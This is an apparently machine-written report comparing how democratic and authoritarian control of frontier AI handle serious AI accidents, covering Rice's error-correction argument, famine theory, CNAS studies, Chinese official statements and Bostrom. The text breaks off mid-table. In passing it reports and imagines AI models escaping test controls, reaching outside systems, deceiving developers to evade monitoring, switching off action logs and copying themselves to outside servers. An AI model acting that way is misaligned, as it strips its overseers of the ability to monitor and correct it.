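# Whether democratic or authoritarian control of frontier AI better protects against serious AI accidents

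## The question and its terms

Condoleezza Rice, the former US Secretary of State who now directs Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that mistakes with advanced AI will happen, and that it is better for them to happen in a democracy, where Congress and reporters will expose them, than in China, where the authorities will hide them. She made the argument in a Stanford Engineering podcast, *The future of emerging technologies*, and concluded that the United States should develop the technology fast, under light regulation.

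This report compares how well democratic and authoritarian control of frontier AI protect people, at home and abroad, from serious accidents. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Under democratic control, the companies and officials in charge answer to voters, courts, legislatures and a free press. Under authoritarian control, they answer to a ruling party or leader whom the public cannot remove.

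Neither definition depends on who owns the developer, since private firms build frontier AI in both the United States and China. Under democratic control, voters influence companies indirectly, through statutes, lawsuits, hearings and bad publicity, and their influence may be weak. Rice's host said that four or five American companies hold most of the power in AI, and that government and universities together control them only "a little bit".

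### Accidents, misuse and intended harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Misuse is harm from a person who uses a system for bad ends, as when a swindler has a properly working chatbot write convincing scam letters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, lists scams, fraud and blackmail among the documented cases of misuse.

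Intended harm is different again, because the owner acquires the system for a purpose that itself injures people. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that develops the Claude models, gives the example of Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric records and communications surveillance for large-scale repression, which is not a malfunction of those systems. Much of Anthropic's case for a democratic lead in AI concerns repression and military power of this sort, and that part of the case does not show which government would cope better with an AI system that fails.

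A serious AI accident happens when an AI system causes large harm that neither its developer nor its user intended, though some cases are borderline.

Harm caused by negligence is a borderline case. Participants in an online discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, disagreed over whether harm that a careless company should have foreseen still counts as an accident. One of them, Rohin Shah, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and also blame Boeing. Counting negligent harm as accidental is better for comparing governments, because a large part of the job of courts, inspectors and reporters is to find out who was careless.

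This report also counts harm from an AI system that works against its own developer as an accident because, as in other accidents, no human intended the harm and the same companies and regulators have to deal with it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes such cases separately as "misalignment" and keeps the word "accident" for cases in which neither the people nor the AI realized what would follow. When an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it, the accident is a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves that phrase for a system outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and judged on evidence up to December 2025 that existing systems were not capable of this. Lesser escapes have happened since. In 2026 an OpenAI model under test got around its controls and affected real infrastructure, and Anthropic's models reached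 outside systems because staff had set up the test environments wrongly.

If someone uses an AI system that is working properly to do harm, the case is misuse. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, follows the same rule.

Legal thresholds for how much harm counts as serious vary widely. A single death is enough for a "serious incident" under the European Union's AI Act, while an early version of New York's frontier AI law required 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, instead defines a catastrophe as an event that calls for the highest level of government response and whose effects are at first "unmanageable or mismanaged". That may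 suit emergency planners, but deaths, injuries and damage are better measures for comparing governments, because a competent government would by definition suffer fewer of the catastrophes Drexel and Withers describe.

A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. The rules also differ on whether near misses count. Sidhu and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act and the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, count only harm that has occurred. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody gets hurt. The difference matters because catastrophic failures of frontier AI have so far mostly been forecast rather than observed, so much of what anyone can learn about how governments handle AI accidents has to come from small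 accidents and near misses.

### Four stages of protection

Protection against accidents has four stages. Prevention stops a failure before it does harm, through testing, careful design and limits on release. Detection means noticing a failure. Disclosure means telling others who can act on it, such as regulators, rival developers or the public. Correction means changing what caused the failure. Rice credits democracies with error correction, which consists of the last three stages. Her argument starts from the premise that prevention will sometimes fail.

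An early AI accident shows how the stages depend on one another. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that later investigations showed the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. If the inquiry had ended with the first explanation, Uber might have improved its cameras and left the real cause alone. The crash was public within days, but fixing its cause required someone with access to the company's internal decisions.

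Each stage also depends on different people and powers. Detection relies on people as well as automated monitors. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of incidents. Disclosure relies on law. The EU's AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent. Correction requires either someone with the power to make a company change its product or a company willing to change it voluntarily.

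A government can therefore be good at one stage and bad at the next. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rated 24 countries on 22 capacities. The Conference is an international body, and the study's writing group came from Chinese institutions. The table matches the four stages to the closest of the 22 capacities.

| Stage | Nearest capacity in the study | Share of the 24 countries with "relatively stable arrangements" |
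|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Limits on permissions and deployment | About a fifth |
| Detection | Identifying risk signals and continuous monitoring | About two-thirds |
| Disclosure | Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |
| Correction | Emergency response, recovery and review afterwards | About 40% |

Many more of these countries have arrangements for noticing a problem than for telling others about it. The ratings are based on public information, as of August 2026, about what countries have set up, so they measure preparation. They don't measure how well the arrangements work under pressure, and a government that wants to look prepared can publish a procedure it never uses.

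Separating the stages also helps clarify arguments that combine them. Drexel and Withers think AI catastrophes are especially likely to begin in China because of the party's drive to speed up AI development, its record of mismanaging crises, and its censorship of information about accidents. Haste weakens prevention, censorship weakens disclosure, and mismanagement is mostly a failure of correction. A country could have any one of these weaknesses without the others. For example, a state that silences reporters might still order every company to fix a fault overnight, and a deadlocked legislature might leave a fault in place for years after a free press exposes it.

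Incident counts can also mislead. The OECD's incident monitor, which collects its cases from media reports, recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards, including misuse, in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025. The count for the first eight months of 2026 was already higher than for all of 2025. The World Internet Conference study warns that such growth is not the same as growth in actual incidents. Comparisons between countries need the same caution, because more accidents come to light where reporters are free to investigate, and a country that suppresses the news will look safer than it is.

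### Who controls frontier AI at the end of 2026

Companies develop frontier AI, and nearly all of them are in the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted the notable AI models of 2025, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. American institutions produced 50 and Chinese institutions 30. South Korea produced five, and France, Britain, Canada and Hong Kong produced one each. Industry accounted for about 92% of the total. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so the count, if anything, overstates how widely frontier development is spread across countries.

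The leading American developers are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and Meta. They count as private enterprises here because their executives mostly decide what to train and when to release it, within American law. That law is a patchwork in which federal memoranda set out how government agencies should use AI, a federal center works on standards, and California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents.

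China's main developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai. They also compete for customers, but they work under a party-state that voters cannot remove. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and other agencies have issued rules on generative AI services, labeling AI-made content, chatbots that imitate people, and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic describes the Chinese labs as under the Communist Party's "jurisdiction and control". The party's jurisdiction is clear, but how closely it directs the labs' daily safety work is a separate factual question. Anthropic is also an interested party, since it competes with these labs and campaigns for tighter limits on their access to chips. In May 2026 it estimated that American systems were at least several months ahead.

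Several Chinese developers often publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, so democratic and authoritarian governments alike then have much less control over it.

Other democracies play a smaller part, but they hold key points in the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, and companies in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply other essential technology. These democracies also regulate and test AI. EU obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier systems. So Europe can inspect frontier AI and set conditions for selling it, but Europeans make few of the decisions about what to build next.

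### Regime type, wealth and the United States

Comparing the American and Chinese records is not enough to show whether democracy makes a country better at handling AI accidents. They are the only two countries at the frontier, and they also differ in income, size, legal tradition and much else, any of which might explain why one handles an accident better.

If democracies turn out to have fewer deadly accidents, the most obvious rival explanation is wealth, which may account for some of the difference. Rich countries can pay for inspectors, laboratories and backup systems, and a large share of established democracies are rich. In the World Internet Conference study, the 13 high-income countries were better prepared overall than the 11 others, although income did not fully account for the differences.

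State capacity, a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions, is separate from both wealth and regime type. An elected government can pass an excellent reporting law but have nobody competent to read the reports, while an unelected one can have first-rate engineers in its ministries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that regulators' shortage of money and expertise most often blocks sound regulation within a country, and that shortage can occur under any constitution. The character of a particular government is a separate matter too, because a reckless leader may follow a cautious one in the same office, under the same laws.

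Political scientists treat democracy as a matter of degree, with several components. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), published by the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, distinguishes electoral democracy, which has free and fair elections and reasonable freedom of speech and association, from liberal democracy, which also has a legislature and courts that check the executive, and a strong rule of law. The report classes China as a closed autocracy, the least free of its four categories. It moved the United States down from liberal to electoral democracy for 2025, the first time in over 50 years that the country had lost the higher status. US elections held steady, but the legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third in one year on V-Dem's measure, to its lowest level in over a century, and freedom of expression and the media was at a 60-year low.

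These scores come from expert judgments, and people will dispute them, but they bear directly on Rice's argument because the two safeguards she names are congressional hearings and investigative reporting. The United States still fits the definition of democratic control, but how well its safeguards work needs to be checked against the record.

Rice moves between a claim about democracies and a claim about the United States. In a September 2024 speech, which Cookson reported for the Atlantic Council, she spoke of free and open nations winning the race together and assessing the risks in the open. In remarks carried by Fox News, she gave the likelihood that China would conceal its failures as a reason why "the United States needs to run fast and hard". The two claims need different evidence. Denmark, Sweden and Norway have the highest democracy scores in the world, according to Nord and colleagues,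 but none produced a notable AI model in 2025. Good evidence that democracies correct their errors would support American control only to the extent that Congress, the courts and the press in the United States still work as their counterparts do in the democracies studied.

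## Why democracies are said to correct errors better

Rice made her argument several times in 2025, on television and on podcasts, usually in a few sentences. Written out as premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

1. Advanced AI will go wrong, in ways that nobody can fully predict.
2. In a democracy, congressional hearings and investigative reporters will bring the failures to light.
3. The Chinese authorities would hide the failures and lie about them, as Rice says they did with Covid.
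4. It is therefore better for the failures to happen in a democracy, so a democracy should lead.

She put the first premise most plainly at a 2026 conference for financial executives, where she said it will never be possible to predict every problem AI will create, according to Funds Society's *Condoleezza Rice warns that the AI race between the United States and China will define the world order*. This makes her case stronger than a claim that American engineers are more careful, because she can grant that American companies will make serious mistakes and still prefer that they make them rather than Chinese companies.

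The argument works only if an American lead changes where failures happen, and the benefit is narrower than Rice implies. Chinese companies will still build advanced AI from second place, and officials there could hide an accident just as easily. But a lead does change who first encounters a new kind of failure. If American developers encounter it first and the details become public, Chinese engineers can learn about it before their own systems are advanced enough to fail in the same way.

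### The theory behind the argument

The idea of judging a political system by how it copes with mistakes owes much to the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies Revisited* (1988), he proposed replacing the question political thinkers had asked since Plato, who should rule, with the question of how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers "without bloodshed, without violence". He wrote that a majority vote to dismiss a government need not be right, or even usually right, but that nobody has yet invented a better procedure. His original 1945 book applied the same idea to policies. According to the United States Studies Centre's *The writer who warned against rising authoritarianism*, he valued democratic institutions because they let people peacefully dismiss rules as well as rulers.

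Popper added that voters have to know whom to blame. He disliked coalition governments because each party can blame the others, and he wanted election day to be a "Day of Judgment" on one responsible government. In American AI policy, responsibility is divided among private companies, federal agencies and the states, so voters angry about an accident may not know whom to punish, and they cannot vote out the head of an AI company. Popper's theory gives good reason to expect that a democracy can eventually drop a bad AI policy, but less reason to expect it to do so before the next generation of models comes out.

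The best-known evidence for the theory concerns famine. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen wrote that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. India's last famine was in 1943, four years before independence. In China, nearly 30 million people died in the famine of 1958–61, and the government kept the policies that caused it in place for three full years. Sen argued that a free press and an opposition tell the government that people are starving, and elections give it a strong reason to act. A government that acts can prevent famine fairly easily, by paying destitute people to work so that they can buy food.

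Some scholars dispute Sen's claim that democracies never have substantial famines. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, tested it against the 1966–67 famine in the Indian state of Bihar, and noted that Sen's argument relies partly on assumptions about human motivation. People also went hungry under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Whether these cases refute Sen depends on what counts as a "substantial" famine, and none was close to China's in scale. His "never" may be too strong, but the contrast between India and China is still striking.

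It is less certain how far Sen's argument about famine applies to AI. Sen thought that political rights help to prevent economic and social disasters in general, but he also called famine the easiest case to analyze. Hunger is visible and governments know the remedy. A fault in an AI model may be invisible to everyone outside the company that built it, and the company's own engineers may not know how to fix it. Sen's mechanism also depends on victims who can vote. If an American model causes an accident in Kenya, Kenyans can complain to American newspapers, but they cannot vote out a member of Congress. The theory therefore implies that a democracy will protect its own citizens better than foreigners.

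The historian Yuval Noah Harari applied the theory to AI in his book *Nexus* (2024). He calls an institution's means of finding and fixing its own errors a self-correcting mechanism. According to Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, he thinks science and democracy mostly have such mechanisms, while religion and totalitarian rule mostly lack them. Another review of *Nexus* describes how he contrasts the Bible with the US Constitution. Believers held the Bible to be the word of God, so nobody could amend it, even where it seemed to condone slavery. The Constitution's framers included a procedure for changing it. That procedure is hard to use, though, and Americans last amended their Constitution in 1992.

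### From a junior engineer to a changed rule

Suppose a junior engineer at an AI company notices that a new model sometimes switches off the log that records its actions. Several people would have to pass on her discovery before any rule changed.

| Step | What could block it in the United States | What could block it in China |
|---|---|---|
| She tells her manager | The manager wants to release the model on time | The same |
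| The company tells a regulator | Executives decide that the fault is too minor for the law to require a report | Executives fear the officials' reaction, or local officials want to protect a successful local company |
| She goes outside the company | She fears losing her job or facing a lawsuit | Censors delete what she posts, and the police may detain her |
| People with the power to act find out | A committee chair refuses to hold a hearing, or the public loses interest | Each level of officials softens the report before passing it up |
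| The rule changes | Congress deadlocks, the president vetoes the bill or a court strikes the rule down | Leaders decide that admitting the fault would embarrass the party |

The first step is much the same in both countries, since managers everywhere have deadlines. The biggest difference comes at the third step. An American engineer whose company ignores her can go to a reporter, a state agency, a lawyer or a member of Congress. These people do not answer to one another, so the company would have to stop all of them to silence her. Several also stand to gain from her story, which gives a reporter a scoop and an opposition politician an issue.

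In China, the regulator, the censor and the police all answer to the same party. Hannah Kelley, then a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), said in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* that whistleblowers there have essentially no protection and rarely get far in raising public awareness. She thought this discourages people from coming forward, because they would face a strong backlash and achieve little.

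China may have the advantage when it comes to fixing a known problem, because few people there can stop leaders who want to act. In the United States, the separate institutions that give people who report a problem several ways to be heard also give opponents of a new rule several places to block it. The theory therefore gives strong support to the claim that democracies are better at disclosing errors, but weaker support to the claim that they are better at correcting them.

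### What rulers do not hear

A ruler who can punish anyone has trouble learning the truth, because the people who know it have reason to keep quiet. This is called the dictator's information problem, and it can arise even when the ruler wants to know the truth. After the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, China built an online disease-reporting system so that local officials could not hide another outbreak from Beijing, but officials in Wuhan still kept early Covid cases out of it.

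*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) describes a trade-off for autocrats, who want to keep critics quiet but need to know what the critics know to govern well. Autocrats have tried to get this information from petitions, secret opinion surveys and statistics instead. China long promoted local officials whose regions grew fast, and many of them responded by manipulating the figures or neglecting pollution and debt.

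Farrell and colleagues argued that AI will make this problem worse, even though software can read millions of posts and records without an official's fear of the boss. A model trained on arrest records to identify likely dissidents will reproduce the police's existing suspicions as if they were findings. Automated censorship also removes information that leaders could use. Farrell and colleagues cited a 2013 study suggesting that China had been slow to remove some online complaints because its leaders found them useful, and automation makes that restraint harder to keep up. AI-written propaganda adds to the confusion, because officials reading the internet can no longer tell what citizens think.

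Democracies get biased software too, but the people it harms can protest or sue. Public feedback can still be faked, however. Farrell and colleagues pointed out that contractors for telecommunications companies had already flooded an American regulator with fake public comments under stolen identities, and that language models would make such fakes much harder to spot.

This argument rests more on reasoning and older examples of bad statistics than on observed failures of government AI. It is also about governments' use of AI, while a serious accident may begin inside a company. It applies to such accidents too if officials rely on AI to decide which complaints deserve attention, because the AI could then screen out warnings about a dangerous product along with political criticism.

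Farrell and colleagues also drew a very different policy conclusion from Rice's. They warned the United States against being drawn into a race for AI dominance and recommended shared international rules, because an autocracy's worst decisions will harm people beyond its borders. One can therefore accept that autocracies correct errors poorly and still reject the conclusion that the United States should "run hard and run fast".

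Harari fears that a paranoid dictator who distrusts everyone around him might come to trust a fallible AI and give it unlimited power, perhaps even the power to launch nuclear weapons (CleanTechnica, 2024). SuperSummary's *Nexus* quotes him calling dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield" and explains that regimes built on faith in an infallible leader may extend the same faith to software. In an interview in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari said that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media.

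Harari offers this as a possibility, and no dictator is known to have done it. The mechanism is plausible, though, and depends on how many people can overrule the leader. An elected president whom the legislature cannot restrain would pose some of the same danger, so the fall in Congress's power that Nord and colleagues recorded for 2025 weakens the protection Harari describes.

### China as the likeliest source of a catastrophe

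Bill Drexel and his co-authors at CNAS have applied this reasoning to AI accidents in China in more detail than Rice has. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Drexel and Kelley, 2023) begins with Chernobyl and argues, for three main reasons, that the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China.

One was appetite for risk. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, against 35% of Americans. Drexel and Kelley also argued that a country trying to catch up usually takes more risks than the leader. They argued that China's drive to lead the world in AI by 2030 resembles earlier campaigns that ended badly, above all the Great Leap Forward, which led to the famine Sen discussed.

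Drexel and Kelley also blamed censorship, which in their view produces "disaster amnesia". Americans who see the results of an accident demand safer practices, but when Chinese censors suppress the news, the public cannot demand them and companies learn little. Drexel and Kelley judged that reform plans had limited effect even after well-publicized scandals, such as the poisoned infant formula of 2008 and the Wenzhou train collision of 2011.

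They also cited mismanagement of crises. At least a million people in China contracted HIV in the 1990s by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions, while local officials suppressed the evidence to protect their careers. Many of the officials were later promoted. If concealment helps a career, officials will have the same reason to conceal an AI accident.

Drexel and Withers repeated the three reasons in 2024, but they also acknowledged that Beijing's sense of being behind could raise the overall danger of an AI catastrophe, because countries that see themselves as slightly behind tend to take the greatest risks. An American lead could therefore make the accidents they fear more likely.

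Drexel nevertheless wanted the United States to extend its lead as far as possible and to spread American AI abroad in place of Chinese systems, because he expected agreements with China to achieve little. In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), also from CNAS, he wrote that China's safety culture was deficient "despite the government's regulations" and was probably the greatest source of catastrophic AI risk. He rated the chances of cooperation with China on such risks as medium-low, which was still the best rating among the four areas he examined, including military norms and genetic engineering.

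Critics have attacked both the evidence and how people use it. The survey and most of the Chinese examples date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that China's AI community had since significantly changed how it views and discusses safety. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called the new China AI Safety and Development Association a pivotal moment, but one facing substantial domestic challenges. Drexel and Kelley had anticipated part of this objection, replying that much of China's AI regulation serves to keep companies obedient and competitive. Kelley also wondered whether Chinese support for safety standards was "all for show". The new institutions do not settle whether that support is sincere, but they make a survey from 2022 a poor guide to current Chinese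 attitudes.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) lists Drexel and Kelley's essay among works that use a supposed arms race with China to justify abandoning long-established safety standards. This is unfair to the essay, in which Drexel and Kelley concede that the United States, as the pioneer, faces a high risk of damaging failures, and urge American companies and officials to strengthen their safety work. The charge fits *Promethean Rivalry* somewhat better, because in it Drexel advises the United States to talk less about risk when promoting its AI abroad.

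In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that most of the speakers at a House hearing entitled "Authoritarians and Algorithms" assumed that the contest between democracy and authoritarianism is what matters, but had no working model of how winning it would produce the benefits they promised. Drexel and his co-authors do better by naming specific causes, but only censorship and the mismanagement that follows from it are features of authoritarian rule itself. A democracy that had fallen behind might take the same risks to catch up, and the public can be optimistic about technology under any government.

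Drexel and Kelley's method is also open to question because they set a collection of Chinese disasters beside a few American examples of reform. A fair test would also count democracies' cover-ups and the Chinese accidents that led to improvements. Their cases do show that Chinese officials have repeatedly hidden serious harm, with grave human consequences, which supports Rice's third premise. But the cases don't establish that China is the most likely origin of an AI catastrophe, because that also depends on who builds the most dangerous systems, and American companies are still ahead. Drexel and Kelley answered that others can steal or copy advanced models and strip out their safety features. That is a real danger, but an unfamiliar failure is still most likely to appear first in the most capable system.

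Rice and the CNAS researchers Drexel and Kelley disagree, perhaps without noticing, about American public opinion. Drexel and Kelley treated Americans' worry about AI as a sign of a healthier attitude to risk. In 2026, Rice described the same worry as a troubling trend and blamed the gloomy stories people hear about the technology. Yet if public pressure makes democracies correct their mistakes, public worry is part of how they do it.

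### Light regulation

Rice's argument that the exposure of mistakes justifies a "light touch" on regulation is weak, because regulation is one of the main ways a democracy acts on what its reporters uncover. In Drexel and Kelley's own example of American correction, Ohio state legislators began work on new safety rules after a train derailed near East Palestine in February 2023 and released a plume of toxic chemicals. Without those rules, publicity would have alarmed people in Ohio but not changed the railroads. Lawsuits and lost customers can also force a company to change, but only once people know that its product hurt them.

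Rules can also help expose failures. A dangerous result in an AI company's internal tests is not visible to the public the way a train derailment is. Unless the law requires the company to report the result, the public will learn of it only if someone leaks it or the company chooses to disclose it.

Rice does not oppose all regulation. She told Fox News in February 2025 that "regulation will come" but should not stop American innovation. In 2026 she proposed a framework among infrastructure providers, AI developers and the federal government to avoid "an AI 9/11". She seems to think the country should build first and regulate as problems appear. That order makes sense if the early failures are small enough to learn from, but a hearing held after an irreversible accident would be too late to correct it.

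Harari has similar worries about unpredictable technology but wants the opposite order, with safeguards first. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for a bookseller, he wrote that driving instructors teach the brakes before the accelerator, and that AI developers are doing the reverse. He has also called for an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for new technology. A writer at Econlib objected that this puts too much trust in the state, and compared it to the view of Rexford Tugwell, a New Deal economist. Tugwell wrote in 1932 that new industries would have to be foreseen and argued for in advance, unlike the car industry, which had grown up without anyone's permission.

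Rice can build a good reply on this objection. If nobody can predict how AI will fail, legislators can't either, and the rules they write today may guard against the wrong failures. Engineers would then spend their time on compliance while the real fault went unnoticed, and the rules might be hard to repeal once agencies and companies had organized around them. Rules could also slow American developers, as Vice President JD Vance warned about "excessive regulation" in Paris in 2025. If China took the lead as a result, new kinds of failure would first appear where officials could hide them.

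The strength of the reply depends on the rule. A law that required approval for every new model, based on a fixed list of dangers, would work only if legislators had guessed the dangers correctly. If approval took several weeks, it would also use up a good part of a lead that Anthropic put at several months or more. A duty to report incidents and legal protection for engineers who speak up require no such guess and need not delay a release.

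Some researchers who share Rice's concern about China want more safety work because they think it would help protect the American lead. Drexel and Withers recommended better testing of advanced models and warned that a public backlash after an accident could hold back American development. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) likewise presented managing AI risks as a way to drive American leadership. Rice's argument is a good reason to avoid rules that are slow, rigid or based on guesswork. But it depends on failures coming to light and on someone fixing them, so it also supports rules that make both happen.

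## The case for strong central control

The case for strong central control is about preventing accidents, while Rice's argument is mostly about what happens after a failure. The case is most persuasive where an accident would be so severe that there would be no chance to learn from it.

Suppose a company's testers find, a week before launch, that their new model sometimes copies itself to outside servers. The company has promised its investors a date, and a rival is about to release a model of its own. Supporters of central control would say that a strong state can protect the public in four ways:

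- It can require approval before release, so that someone who does not profit from the launch sees the test results.
- It can take the model offline overnight if the fault turns up later, without first winning a lawsuit.
- It can override investors, who lose money from a delay and might otherwise lobby against one.
- It can plan beyond the next election, and so accept slower growth now in return for safety years later.

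China has the power to stop companies. In November 2020, regulators halted the $34 billion stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, gives examples involving AI. By February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, the authorities had told Tencent and Ant not to offer it, and Apple later removed about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders. Zhang wrote that Chinese regulators moved far faster in their 2020–22 crackdown on technology companies than American and European regulators, whom legislatures and courts often slow down.

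These orders concerned finance, competition and what people could read. They show that officials can stop a company, but not that officials would recognize a dangerous model or stop a company because of one.

There is also some evidence that investors have less influence over AI policy in China than in the United States. Sheehan (2024) observed in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that technology executives often dominate the American debate, while Chinese officials fill their advisory bodies mostly with academics. In 2023, two of the most influential of these academics, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Lan Xue, joined Western colleagues in asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

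Hardly anyone seems to defend all four claims together as an argument about AI accidents. Chinese officials come closest, but they praise planning and coordination without saying outright that unelected rule is safer. Gardels argues in *Why China Will Rule AI* (2026) that open societies are at a disadvantage, but a country could dominate AI and still have more accidents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some technologies would require much stronger prevention, but he does not choose a type of government. Zhang documents China's power to stop companies and is also one of the main critics of how China uses it.

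### China's official case

In October 2023, Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls on countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The following July, the Communist Party's leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in their main policy plan. Sheehan pointed out that they listed AI alongside food, drugs and biosecurity, which suggests that they had in mind large threats to public safety as well as unwelcome speech. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI an "international public good" and says countries can make it safe only by working together.

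The fullest statement of this case is Xi's (2026) speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. He credited China's progress to "an efficient market and a well-functioning government" working together, and pointed to the new five-year plan. The claim that China has a better political system is mostly implicit. The China Media Project (2026), which studies official Chinese language, found the same implication in a later official article that contrasted nationally coordinated leadership with short-term, zero-sum calculation. Beijing Review's *Balancing capability and responsibility* (2026) attributes a distinctively Chinese way of governing AI to the country's development model and philosophy.

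These are statements of intent, and their key word, "controllable", is ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, noted that it can mean AI under political control, AI secure against hackers, or AI that China makes itself. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes control of information as a core design requirement of the Chinese system. But Arcesati also found that Xi's speech contained his first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular, so the official concern is no longer only about content.

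In the same DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, offered a simple explanation for the change. In her view, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and are paying more attention now that those models are near the frontier. If she is right, the system's capacity for long-term planning did not lead officials to prepare especially early.

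China's official case also conflicts with the argument that central control is safer because the state can stop a dangerous system. People's Daily's *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (2026) used a comparison from a *New York Times* commentary, in which one approach treats AI like nuclear weapons and controls it strictly, while the other treats it like nuclear energy and shares it. The newspaper presented AI as something that should benefit everyone, and Xi encouraged open source in his speech. But no official can take an open-weight model offline overnight once people have downloaded it, so China gives up part of its power to stop AI systems by promoting such models.

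Some Chinese writers argue that talk of AI risk is itself a way to compete. A 2026 commentary translated by the newsletter Sinocism complained that certain countries use governance to protect their own advantage. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) makes the argument in more detail. Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, asks why countries go back to competing each time their scientists and officials agree that AI threatens everyone. Dong's explanation is that nobody can yet prove which AI risk is greatest, so each side promotes the definition that suits it. Americans stress existential risk from frontier models, which makes their companies indispensable partners in controlling it. Europeans stress ethics, where they have regulatory experience. China calls safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance.

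Dong still wanted solid technical research and practical safeguards, however people define the risks. The argument is a useful warning about motives, but a country can have a selfish reason for describing a real danger. The argument also does little to support central control. If experts can't agree on the main danger, a central authority has to choose one definition for everyone, and nobody else will be looking for the dangers it leaves out. Dong recommended "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try different models and learn from one another, an approach closer to Popper's view of politics than to central control.

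### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people can't put back a ball they have drawn.

His main example is a world in which anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists in the 1930s did not know that a bomb would need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If bombs had been easy to make, a ban on physics research would only have delayed the discovery, and even a tiny share of people willing to destroy a city would have been enough to destroy hundreds.

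Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the worst crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

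He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and only some of them involve accidents.

| Type | Source of the danger | Example | Accident or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Homemade atomic bombs | Deliberate misuse |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain from a step that could devastate the world | A nuclear first strike that the victim could not answer | Usually deliberate, but includes racing to launch unsafe AI |
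| 2b | Many people each do a little harm | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Unintended, but gradual |
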